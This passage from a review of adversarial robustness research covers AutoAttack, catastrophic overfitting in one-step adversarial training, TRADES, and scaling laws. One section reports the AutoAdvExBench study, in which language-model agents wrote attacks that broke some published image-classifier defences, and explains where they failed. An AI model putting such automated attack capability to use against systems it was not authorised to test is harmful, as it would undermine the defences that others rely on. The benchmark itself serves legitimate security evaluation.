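The DLR loss is positive when the prediction is wrong. If the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the first class is correct, the loss is −(2 − 1)/(2 − 0) = −0.5. Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 makes the cross-entropy gradient vanish but leaves the DLR loss at −0.5.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein found that some of the attacks failed badly against certain defences, but at least one always worked well. Attacks with similar success rates often succeeded on different images, so the combination was stronger than any single attack.

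*RobustBench* (2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, tests models with AutoAttack. By 2022, it covered more than 120 models, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Each entry lists the model's accuracy under AutoAttack and the best known estimate of its robustness, which can come from another attack. The second figure is an important safeguard because developers can adapt their models to any fixed test, even unintentionally.

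*VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used benchmark of its kind, but criticises it for listing only robust models. Readers therefore can't see from the leaderboard how much clean accuracy a model loses compared with an undefended one.

*AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reports that Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models with AutoAttack. For all but one, they measured lower robust accuracy than the developers had published, often by more than 10 percentage points. Some of these defences masked gradients, so the usual drop for adversarially trained networks is smaller.

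AutoAttack is consistent with the argument by Tramèr and colleagues that attacks must be adapted to each defence. It uses a defence's gradients unmodified, so when they are useless, only its gradient-free component, Square Attack, can help. AutoAttack works well on a network with standard layers and PGD training, but a detector or a heavily randomised defence still needs an attack designed for it. For such a defence, AutoAttack is a minimum requirement, and a good score is weak evidence of robustness.

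### Stronger attacks and the order of defences

AutoAttack isn't the strongest possible test, even for adversarially trained networks. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses the known problem that cross-entropy can be higher for a correct answer than for a wrong one. Its attack first lowers the probability of the correct class, then works down the list of other classes, lowering the probability of each so that the leading wrong class can overtake the correct one.

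The table gives attack success rates against wide residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 with plain PGD training or one of three later variants of it (MART, HAT and LOAT). Each attack ran for 500 steps with a perturbation limit of 8/255. A lower success rate means a more robust model.

| Attack | PGD training | MART | HAT | LOAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 57.9% | 51.5% | 48.8% | 46.9% |
| Auto-PGD | 58.4% | 52.5% | 49.6% | 47.5% |
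| Carlini-Wagner | 58.1% | 57.7% | 54.0% | 50.9% |
| SDM | 60.3% | 58.6% | 54.7% | 52.7% |

The four training methods rank in the same order in every row, and they did so on the two other image collections, with a smaller network and under the ℓ2 norm. The gaps between them changed a good deal, however. MART appears to beat plain PGD training by 6.4 percentage points under PGD but by only 1.7 points under SDM, so most of its apparent advantage on this network came from being harder for PGD to attack.

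Liu and colleagues say that SDM alone performs about as well as the whole of AutoAttack, and that the two together do better still. In their own results, Auto-PGD did slightly better than SDM on CIFAR-10 at budgets of 16/255 and above, which contradicts their claim that SDM is the strongest single attack at every budget.

Other researchers have tried to make testing faster or more automatic. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* describes a program that chooses the combination of attacks, using AutoAttack's components as building blocks. Talluri's software first measures how well a network separates the classes internally, which is about 30 times faster than running a full attack. He reports a rank correlation of at least 0.81 with AutoAttack, which means the two methods put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. The measure is useful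 for screening, but the evidence comes from a single author's preprint, and he notes that it has been validated only on convolutional networks.

So far, stronger attacks of the same kind have narrowed the gaps between adversarially trained models more than they have changed their ranking. The larger changes in ranking involve defences that mask their gradients, such as purification with diffusion models, whose measured robustness falls sharply once the attacker computes the gradients correctly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still lists adversarial training among the few defences that withstand adaptive attacks, but notes that it scales poorly to large models.

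### AI agents that break defences

If every defence needs its own attack, testing depends on a small number of experts. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured whether large language models could do the testing instead. They searched more than 600,000 research papers for defences with public code, then filtered the results automatically and by hand to 211 papers. Most of the code no longer ran, and they ended up with 51 working implementations. They added 24 simplified ones from an online course on testing defences.

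An AI agent receives the defence's code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and must return adversarial versions of the images. The researchers count a defence as broken if its accuracy on these versions falls below half of its clean accuracy. This standard is hard to meet against adversarially trained models. The MIT group's wide CIFAR-10 network kept slightly more than half of its clean accuracy under 20-step PGD, so it would not count as broken even if an agent ran the same attack perfectly.

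General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. The researchers then built an agent that works in four stages: run the defence, make it differentiable, try FGSM, and extend this to a multi-step attack. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, it broke 11 of the 51 research implementations (21%) and 13 of the 24 simplified ones (54%). The older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the simplified ones (75%), but far fewer of the others. (The paper variously gives 13%, 6 of 51 and 9 of 51 for this result.)

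Most failures came from trouble with the defences' code rather than from not knowing the attacks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 research implementations running in the required form and made 22 differentiable. FGSM worked on 13 of these and the multi-step attack on 11. None of the language models broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. Giving an agent the published attack on a defence didn't help much.

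When a defence had obfuscated gradients, the agent could take steps along the gradient but never worked out why they didn't produce a successful attack. Human experts had the same difficulty before 2018. Better coding agents should overcome the software problems, and agents have improved quickly since these tests, so the 21% from early 2025 is not a guide to what an attacker could automate now.

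## Cheaper adversarial training and its sudden failures, 2019 to 2026

PGD training had remained effective under stricter white-box tests, but few laboratories had enough computing power to use it on large photographs. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, note that two groups had needed 53 and 128 graphics processors to train ImageNet classifiers adversarially. Researchers have since reduced the computation required, first by reusing gradients and then by returning to a single attack step. A classifier trained with single-step attacks can lose nearly all its robustness within one pass through the data, and much of the later work tries to explain or prevent this.

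### Free adversarial training

To update the weights, a developer already runs a backward pass through every layer. Extending that pass by one layer also gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. PGD training computes pixel gradients in separate passes, whereas the "free" method of Shafahi and colleagues takes both gradients from the same one:

1. Take a batch of images and add the current perturbation δ.
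2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradients for the weights and the pixels.
3. Update the weights to lower the loss.
4. Move δ by ε in the direction given by the signs of the pixel gradients, and clip it to the budget.
5. Repeat steps 1 to 4 on the same batch m times, then start the next batch from the δ left over.

Each pass provides only one attack step, so the method has to replay every batch m times to build up a stronger attack. Dividing the number of rounds through the data by m keeps the total computation constant. With m = 8, 200 rounds become 25, with each batch replayed eight times. Too many replays harm accuracy because the network trains on the same few images for too long.

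On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, ordinary training of a wide network took 780 minutes, free training with m = 8 took 785, and seven-step PGD training took 5,418. The free network classified 86.0% of clean images correctly and 46.8% under 20-step PGD, compared with 87.3% and 45.8% for the PGD-trained network. On CIFAR-100, the free network did better on both measures. Shafahi and colleagues also trained an ImageNet classifier in two days on four graphics processors, and it was 40% accurate against PGD.

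Free training is still in use. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) relies on it for all its adversarially trained models.

### One step from a random start

Free training takes full-size FGSM steps and yet produces networks that resist PGD, which plain FGSM training doesn't. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, suspected that the starting point made the difference. FGSM starts from the clean image, while free training starts from the previous batch's perturbation. That perturbation has little to do with the new images, so they guessed that any non-zero start would work and used a random one:

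δ₀ uniform between −ε and +ε, δ = clip(δ₀ + α sign(∇ₓL(x + δ₀)), −ε, +ε).

Tramèr and colleagues had also taken a random step before the gradient step, but their gradient step was smaller, and their network had failed against multi-step attacks. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, tested with 50-step PGD from ten starting points.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
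|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 |
| FGSM from the clean image, stopped early | 71.1% | 38.9% | 8 |
| Random start, step of 8/255 | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 10/255 | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 |
| Random start, step of 16/255 | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 |
| Free, eight replays | 78.4% | 46.2% | 21 |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 |

Wong and colleagues reported training a robust CIFAR-10 classifier in 6 minutes, compared with 80 hours for the original PGD training. Most of the speedup came from changes unrelated to the attack, including a learning rate that rises and falls and lower-precision arithmetic, both taken from DAWNBench, a competition for fast training. With these techniques and a different network, PGD training time also fell from 4,966 minutes to 69. Replacing PGD's seven steps with one then made training another 5.7 times faster but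 lowered robust accuracy by 4.6 percentage points. The claim that one step is as effective as PGD holds only against the older PGD result of 45.8% robust accuracy.

On ImageNet, their method reached 43% robust accuracy in 12 hours, at the much smaller budget of 2/255. The best earlier result they knew of used free training and took 50 hours.

With a budget of 8/255 and a step of 8/255, about half of the pixels with a positive gradient end at the upper limit, and the rest end somewhere between no change and the limit. With a step of 16/255, where training fails, all of these pixels end at the limit wherever they started, so every change has full size, as in plain FGSM.

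Wong and colleagues thought the failure might come from training only on images in which every pixel is changed by the maximum amount, +ε or −ε. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) tested this in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* by running ten-step PGD and then setting each pixel's change to +ε or −ε. Training on these images gave 50.6% robust accuracy, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD training and zero for FGSM training. Changes of this size therefore do no harm if their signs are well chosen.

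They argue instead that the random start helps by shortening the perturbation. With a step of size ε, the perturbation's root-mean-square size falls from ε to about 0.82ε, and FGSM's linear approximation is more accurate over shorter distances. If so, a random start should help less as the budget grows. At 16/255, FGSM training with a random start gave 22.2% robust accuracy, compared with 30.7% for ten-step PGD training.

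### What catastrophic overfitting looks like

Wong and colleagues named the sudden failure catastrophic overfitting. A developer who measures accuracy only against the training attack will not notice it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at 8/255. Accuracy on validation images under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% in one pass through the data, while the network still resisted FGSM. When he repeated the run, saving the weights every 25 batches, he found that the main drop took only 75 batches. In another run, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% over the 100 batches in which PGD accuracy fell from 44% to 11%.

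Accuracy against FGSM often jumps as well. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a network using random-start FGSM at 16/255, and it collapsed in the 13th pass. Its accuracy was 34.3% against FGSM and 26.0% against ten-step PGD at its most robust point, and 76.6% and 0.0% by the end of training. A short PGD attack can also miss the failure. In Pan's experiment, accuracy against three-step PGD rose to 86% while ten-step PGD defeated the network.

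The end state is the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues had described, where the loss surface curves so that a single gradient step barely raises the loss. The newer work shows that a network can be truly robust before it reaches that minimum. When Wong and colleagues stopped plain FGSM training early, the network had 38.9% robust accuracy. Researchers who tested only the finished network had missed this robust phase.

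In *SORA*, Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) mapped the bend by attacking a collapsed network with FGSM steps of different sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply at a step of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting, because the network has adapted to the step size used in training.

### Remedies

Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, keeps the loss closer to linear within the budget, so that a single step misses less. With η a random change within the budget, it adds a multiple of

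1 − cos(∇ₓL(x), ∇ₓL(x + η))

to the training loss. The penalty is zero when the two gradients point the same way. To lower it, the developer has to differentiate a gradient, which needs a second round of backpropagation and uses up much of the time that one-step training saves.

Using stronger noise takes much less computation. *Make Some Noise* (De Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) introduced N-FGSM, which draws the random start from a range wider than the budget ε and doesn't clip the result. It treats the noisy image as an augmented training image and attacks that. If the noise reaches 2ε and the step is ε, a pixel can move by up to 3ε, so the network trains on some changes larger than an attacker is allowed to make.

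Other methods vary the step size. You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, describe FGSM-CKPT, which uses checkpoints to generate attacks with varying step sizes, and ATAS, which uses an adaptive step size instead of a fixed one. A shorter step is less likely to jump over a region of high loss.

SORA, the method of Teymourian and colleagues, estimates the best step from the curvature of the loss. Let g be the gradient at the attack's starting point, p its signs, and g′ the gradient at the attacked image. One-step training already computes g, and extending the backward pass for the weight update by one layer gives g′, as in free training. SORA computes

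v = p·g′ / ‖g‖₁, α* = α₀ / (1 − v),

and caps α* at 2ε. In one dimension, suppose the loss has a slope of 4 at the start and 2 after a step of 0.02. The slope is falling by 2 for every 0.02, so it reaches zero, and the loss peaks, at 0.04. The formula agrees, since v = 0.5 and 0.02/(1 − 0.5) = 0.04. If the loss is linear, v = 1 and the method takes the longest step allowed.

SORA keeps α₀ at 0.02, averages v over recent batches, and applies the result to the next batch. It draws each pixel's step at random between zero and α*. α* stayed at the cap for nearly the whole run on CIFAR-10 but kept changing on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images.

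Other remedies also did poorly on PathMNIST. At 8/255, N-FGSM had 1.9% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 35.5% for SORA. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the two scored 15.5% and 18.6%. Teymourian and colleagues used each competing method's best published settings, which came from other datasets, so developers who tune for their own images might do better. The researchers also searched for better settings, but found none that worked well on PathMNIST without doing much worse on other datasets.

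They stress the value of varied perturbations, but the step-size rule mattered more in their own test. Removing the random draw for each pixel lowered accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD only from 45.6% to 45.4%, while removing the curvature-based step size lowered it to 17.2%.

You and Lee change the loss and leave the attack alone. With f(x) for the class scores, they train on

L(f(x)) + (f(x + δ) − f(x))·∇L(f(x)) + ¼‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖²,

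where ∇L is the gradient with respect to the scores. This is never smaller than the loss on the attacked image, and minimising it also keeps the scores from changing much. They report higher robustness when they add it to existing one-step methods. But the bound applies only to the δ that the attack found, so it gives no guarantee about a damaging change that FGSM missed.

### Three recent explanations

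Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, attribute the collapse to the classifier forgetting features that serve several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. They measure which features contribute to each class's score on attacked images, then add up the positive similarities between classes. In one-step training on CIFAR-10, this total fell to 2.1 after the collapse, when robust accuracy was near zero.

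The evidence is a correlation, so the forgetting could be a result of the collapse rather than its cause. The measure also tracks robustness only loosely. In PGD training at 8/255, it fell from 25.6 to 9.0 between the best and last saved networks, while robust accuracy fell only from 47.8% to 42.5%. Wei and colleagues use the same idea to explain robust overfitting, which is gradual, so the idea doesn't explain why one-step training fails within a hundred batches.

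Zhao and colleagues compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants by adding a trigger pattern to training images. In their account, the changes FGSM makes to images come to contain a weak pattern for each class, and the network learns to read the class from that pattern. This resembles the label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues found in 2016. Their account also explains why accuracy on FGSM images jumps.

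Their best evidence comes from an experiment in which they estimated the common pattern for each class from a running average of the attacks, then added a training term that pushed new perturbations away from it. With this term, random-start training at 16/255 finished with 34.0% accuracy under ten-step PGD instead of zero. This supports the explanation but doesn't prove it, because many unrelated penalties also prevent collapse. The network's accuracy fell to 21.0% under 50-step PGD and 14.8% under AutoAttack, so it was much less robust than the ten-step result suggested.

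Another result only partly supports the comparison with backdoors. Fine-tuning on clean images, a standard way to remove backdoors, restored some robustness, but it soon collapsed again. Zhao and colleagues report more lasting success from penalizing weights that are far from their layer's average.

Pan investigated why training doesn't reverse the collapse. He saved a moving average of the weights and tested networks at points on the line between that average and the current weights. After the collapse, accuracy against ten-step PGD fell by a relative 69% to 77% along this line, while the training loss changed by no more than 7.5%. If the loss barely changes in that direction, it provides little gradient to move the weights back.

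The flat loss is useful evidence about why the collapse lasts, but even a small change in this loss can matter. Pan's training protocol smooths the labels, giving wrong classes part of the target probability, which keeps the loss above roughly 1.4 even for a perfect classifier. A network that guesses has a loss of 2.3, so a 7.5% change can be a sizeable share of the possible improvement.

He also reports that the averaged weights kept 44% to 46% accuracy throughout the event. This would be expected under almost any explanation over 100 batches, because the newest 100 batches make up only about 5% of the average. His longer comparison, of 11 CIFAR-10 runs that collapsed, is more informative. The averaged weights collapsed 6 to 24 passes later in four of those runs and never collapsed in the other seven.

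Pan proposes resetting the weights to the average when validation accuracy under PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. He combined this with a one-step method that collapsed in half of its CIFAR-10 runs. All four runs with the reset rule stayed robust, but the rule was triggered in only one of them. He acknowledges that four successes are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%. Resetting also failed to prevent collapse in plain FGSM training, because the average eventually drifts too. His account of the drift as random movement therefore doesn't fit this type of training, on which he made most of his measurements.

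The three explanations can all be partly right, because one concerns what the network stops using, another what it uses instead, and the third why it doesn't recover. The curvature account is better supported as an explanation of the onset. In one run, Teymourian and colleagues saw the cosine between g and g′ start to fall about 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The curvature account also led to remedies that work across several datasets.

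### The FastAT Benchmark

Developers of one-step methods had reported results with different networks, training lengths and data, which made the methods hard to compare. Pan and Yao (*FastAT Benchmark*, 2026) reimplemented more than 20 methods and trained them all at 8/255 for 100 passes, with the same optimiser, batch size and image augmentation and no extra data. They used an 18-layer residual network for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a close variant for TinyImageNet. Each result is the average of three runs.

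The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack. Times are for CIFAR-10.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | TinyImageNet, AutoAttack | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 69.2% | 37.3% | 14.9% | 33 |
| Random-start FGSM | 77.7% | 43.1% | 16.3% | 32 |
| Free | 75.2% | 44.3% | 13.5% | 33 |
| N-FGSM | 78.6% | 47.8% | 18.8% | 32 |
| GradAlign | 79.4% | 48.0% | 17.9% | 94 |
| FGSM-RS-CS (smooths convergence) | 80.5% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 30 |
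| LIET (removes label information) | 80.7% | 50.0% | 19.9% | 43 |
| NuAT (penalises changes in scores) | 81.0% | 50.1% | 10.2% | 49 |
| PGD | 85.4% | 44.3% | 17.0% | 116 |
| PGD with averaged weights | 82.4% | 50.5% | 19.8% | 117 |

Pan and Yao conclude that good one-step methods can match or beat PGD training. This holds against plain PGD training, but that is a poor baseline because it apparently lacked weight averaging. They say that every method used averaging, yet they list PGD with averaged weights separately. On CIFAR-10, LIET and NuAT came within half a percentage point of the averaged version in 37% and 42% of the time. LIET also matched it on TinyImageNet, where NuAT did badly. Pan helped develop LIET, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

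GradAlign took about 10 hours on TinyImageNet, compared with 8 for PGD. FGSM-PGI, which starts each attack from perturbations saved in earlier passes, came close to PGD in accuracy but needed 18.6 gigabytes of memory on that dataset, compared with 4.6 for PGD. Free training no longer appeared to match PGD on any of the three datasets once PGD used averaged weights.

Average accuracies greatly understate the risk of collapse. Pan and Yao kept the saved network with the best validation accuracy under ten-step PGD, which is why plain FGSM scored 37.3% instead of zero. Some methods were still unstable, with a standard deviation between runs of 5.3 percentage points for random-start FGSM and 25.3 for a method called ELLE, compared with 0.15 for PGD with averaged weights.

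### When to train with one step

One-step training is now a defensible choice for small images at budgets up to 8/255, provided the developer uses a newer method and checks for collapse. N-FGSM takes little compute and is a reasonable place to start, while LIET is more robust but takes about a third more time. For larger photographs, the evidence best supports much smaller budgets, such as the 2/255 that Wong and colleagues used on ImageNet.

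The check, ten-step PGD on 1,000 validation images, takes about 10,000 forward and backward passes, compared with 98,000 for one round of one-step training on the other 49,000 CIFAR-10 images. If robustness collapses, a developer who has saved the weights after each round can go back to the last robust network. The finished network still needs to be tested with AutoAttack on separate images, because in one of Pan's runs the network kept its validation accuracy under PGD but lost its robustness on test images.

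One-step training remains risky at a budget of 16/255. Random-start FGSM collapsed completely there, the network that Zhao and colleagues rescued from collapse had only 14.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, and the FastAT Benchmark didn't test budgets above 8/255. One-step training can also fail at 8/255 on unfamiliar kinds of image, as N-FGSM did on medical images. A collapsed network gives no useful protection against an attacker with the weights, so PGD training is the safer choice in both cases if the developer has the computing time. On CIFAR-10, it took about two and a half to four times as long as the better one-step methods.

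## Accuracy, data and model size, 2018 to 2026

PGD training avoids the sudden collapses of one-step training, but the MIT group's wide CIFAR-10 network, trained this way, lost about 8 percentage points of clean accuracy and still misclassified more than half of the test images under attack. Researchers then asked whether robustness has to reduce clean accuracy, and how much extra data and larger networks could help. Between 2018 and 2024, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% to 74%, and clean accuracy rose too.

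### A problem in which robustness costs accuracy

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues constructed a classification problem in which no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. Each of the other d features is only weakly correlated with y and follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small.

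With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single one predicts the label correctly only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has a mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will favour this average, because the strong feature alone is right only 95% of the time.

An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can move the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y. The average of the weak features then indicates the wrong class, and accuracy falls to 0.1%. The attacker can't flip the strong feature, because turning +1 into −1 takes a change of 2. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is therefore 95% accurate with or without the attack.

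Mixing the two kinds of feature doesn't help much. On clean data, the strong feature and the weak average disagree about 5% of the time, and the average is then nearly always right. Under attack, they disagree about 95% of the time, and the strong feature is right. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of disagreements, or its clean errors would exceed 1%. Under attack, it is therefore right at most a fifth of 95% of the time, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues prove a general bound, which with these numbers limits robust accuracy to 19 times the clean error rate.

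According to this explanation, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy because it makes a network ignore patterns that predict the class but that an attacker can reverse. The researchers built such patterns into the problem, so it shows that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict but doesn't establish that they do for photographs.

### Are image classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes don't overlap in this way. They found that the closest two images from different classes in the CIFAR-10 training set are 0.21 apart in ℓ∞ distance, which means that some pixel value differs by about 54 steps out of 255. An attacker altering both images by 8/255 would close only 16 of those steps. A function therefore exists that correctly classifies every image and all its permitted variants, so Yang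 and colleagues blamed the loss of accuracy on current training methods.

Distances between sampled images are weak evidence for this, because the ℓ∞ distance is only the largest of 3,072 differences, and almost any two unrelated pictures differ a lot in at least one of them. In the problem that Tsipras and colleagues constructed, two inputs also usually differ by more than 5 in some feature, over eighty times the attacker's budget, yet the trade-off provably holds. Yang and colleagues showed that a function can be accurate and robust on the pictures in the collection. It is harder to establish whether a network can learn such a function that also works on new pictures.

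### TRADES

Whatever the cause of the conflict, a developer can choose how much clean accuracy to give up. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the errors under attack into two parts. Some images are wrong before any attack. Others are right but lie close enough to the decision boundary for a permitted change to push them across it. Their training method, TRADES, has a term for each:

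min over θ of E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max over δ in S of KL( f(x) ‖ f(x + δ) ) ].

f(x) is the vector of class probabilities, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the sum over classes of p ln(p/p′), where p is the probability on the clean image and p′ the probability on the attacked one. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the probabilities caused by an attack within the budget, and doesn't use the label. The weight β sets the balance between the two terms, and β = 0 gives ordinary training.

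A two-class example shows the effect of the weight β. Network A gives the correct class a probability of 0.90 on the clean image and 0.60 under attack. Network B gives it 0.70 and 0.65. With β = 1, the loss is 0.33 for A and 0.36 for B, so A scores slightly better because of its higher probability on the clean image. With β = 6, the loss is 1.46 for A and 0.39 for B, so B scores much better because its probability changes less under attack.

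On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues reported that TRADES reached 88.6% clean accuracy and 49.1% under 20-step PGD with β = 1, compared with 84.9% and 56.6% with β = 6. The RobustBench leaderboard lists the β = 6 network at 53.08% under AutoAttack. It gets 15.1% of images wrong without an attack, and the attack causes errors on another 31.8%, for a total error of 46.9%. Talluri cites later work showing that TRADES can mask gradients with some settings, so a network trained with it needs testing with other attacks besides PGD.

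### Why robust learning can need more examples

A network may also lack robustness because it has seen too few images. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes of points scattered by noise around the centres θ and −θ. Suppose each point has 10,000 entries, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 5. A simple learner multiplies each training example by its label and uses the average of the results as the weights w of a linear classifier.

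With one training example, each weight is +1 or −1 plus noise five times as large. The noise in different weights largely cancels on clean inputs. The classifier's margin, the score in favour of the correct class, averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it still classifies more than 99.9% of these inputs correctly.

The noise doesn't cancel against an attacker, because the attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, which includes the noise in every weight. The weights here have an average size of about 4.1, so an attack with ε = 0.5 subtracts about 20,000 from a margin of 10,000, and the classifier gets almost every input wrong. With ten training examples, the average size falls to about 1.5, so the attack subtracts only about 7,500 and the classifier is right more than 99% of the time.

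Schmidt and colleagues prove that this gap grows with the number of input values d. If the noise grows as the fourth root of d, one example is still enough for good clean accuracy, but the number needed for robust accuracy grows roughly as √d. No learning method can avoid this growth on their distribution. They describe a second distribution, in which each input value is one of only two numbers, and show that rounding removes the need for extra examples there. This fits the earlier finding that rounding does almost as well as PGD training on MNIST.

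### Robust overfitting

The shortage of data also shows up during training, as overfitting. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* that robust test accuracy peaks soon after the developer first lowers the learning rate, then declines slowly while robust accuracy on the training images keeps rising. The fall of about 5 percentage points that Wei and colleagues measured in PGD training is an example of this decline. Longer runs rarely do this much harm in ordinary training, and developers had assumed the same of adversarial training.

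The remedy for this overfitting is early stopping. The developer sets aside some training images, attacks them with PGD after each pass through the rest, and keeps the weights that classify the attacked images most accurately. Rice and colleagues reported that PGD training with early stopping matched nearly all the newer training methods of the time, including TRADES. Of the other remedies they tried, including stronger weight decay and image augmentation, only adding unlabelled images did better than early stopping alone.

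RobustBench lists the early-stopped network at 85.34% clean accuracy and 53.42% under AutoAttack, both slightly higher than the TRADES network. The comparison favours early stopping a little, because the early-stopped network had layers twice as wide. Still, the result raises doubts about any method from before 2020 whose developers compared it with the final weights of a PGD-trained network.

### Unlabelled and generated images

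In *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues used unlabelled pictures to supply the missing examples. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, used it to label 500,000 similar pictures from the web, and trained a robust network on both sets with a TRADES-style loss. The ordinary classifier isn't robust, but it only has to label unmodified pictures. In the example above, a classifier trained on one labelled point could correctly label nine more, and their average would then give a robust classifier. Carmon and colleagues proved that unlabelled data closes the gap in this way on the distribution from Schmidt and colleagues.

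Suitable pictures aren't always available, so Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained generative models on the CIFAR-10 training images alone, sampled new pictures, and labelled them with an ordinary classifier. Even unrealistic images drawn from a simple Gaussian distribution gave some improvement. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a newer diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture over many small steps. They reported that robust overfitting largely went away with enough generated images.

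The accuracies in the table are from RobustBench. The name of a wide residual network (WRN) gives its number of layers and then its width, so WRN-28-10 has 28 layers and is ten times as wide as the basic version.

| Training | Network | Parameters | Added images | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (Mądry and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 46 million | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (Zhang and colleagues) | WRN-34-10 | 46 million | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
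| PGD, stopped early (Rice and colleagues) | WRN-34-20 | 185 million | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 from the web | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 100 million generated | 87.50% | 63.38% |
| Gowal and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 36 million | 20 million generated | 92.44% | 67.31% |
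| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |

Adding images raised accuracy under attack more than adding parameters did. With 100 million generated images, making the network seven times as large raised accuracy by 2.7 percentage points. In 2020 work by some of the same researchers, the larger network reached 57.14% without added images and 65.87% with extra images from the web, a gain of 8.7 points. An 18-layer network with about 11 million parameters, trained on generated images, reached 58.50%, which is higher than the larger network's accuracy without added images.

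The quality of the generated images mattered too. Using the same WRN-28-10 and a fifth as many generated images, Wang and colleagues scored 3.9 points higher than Gowal and colleagues, though they changed other training details. A generator trained only on CIFAR-10 uses no new photographs. It probably helps because its variations are harder to memorise than 50,000 fixed images.

### Scaling laws for adversarial training

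If more images and larger networks both help, a developer needs to know how to divide computation between them and how much adding more can help. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained wide residual networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven versions of three generators, with Fréchet inception distances (FIDs) from 1.65 to 35.54. FID is a measure of image quality that is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones.

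They attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD and fitted a formula to the resulting loss. For perfect images, with an FID of zero, the formula is

L = A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, E, a and b are constants from the fit. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grows. E is the loss that remains however large both become. For imperfect images, B and E depend on the FID. The formula also gave accurate predictions for two generator settings left out of the fit, but it fitted poorly when the researchers included the worst images, so they built a more complex version that covers those too.

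With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at almost the same rate. According to the fit, the best use of ten times the computation is a network about 3.0 times as large and 3.3 times as many images. With the worst images, an analysis of the training curves indicated that much more of the extra computation should go to the network, because additional poor images add little.

Earlier researchers had used networks that were too large for their data. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a WRN-82-8 with 79 million parameters, using about as much computation as Wang and colleagues used for their 267-million-parameter network. The smaller network reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger one. Developers can use even smaller networks, since halving the recommended size adds only about 10% to the training computation and the finished classifier takes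 less computation to run.

Their largest network, a WRN-94-16 trained with 300 million distinct generated images, set a record for robust accuracy of 73.71%, with a clean accuracy of 93.68%. Training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. An attacker with the weights could still fool it on 21% of the images it had classified correctly, compared with 49% for the original PGD-trained network.

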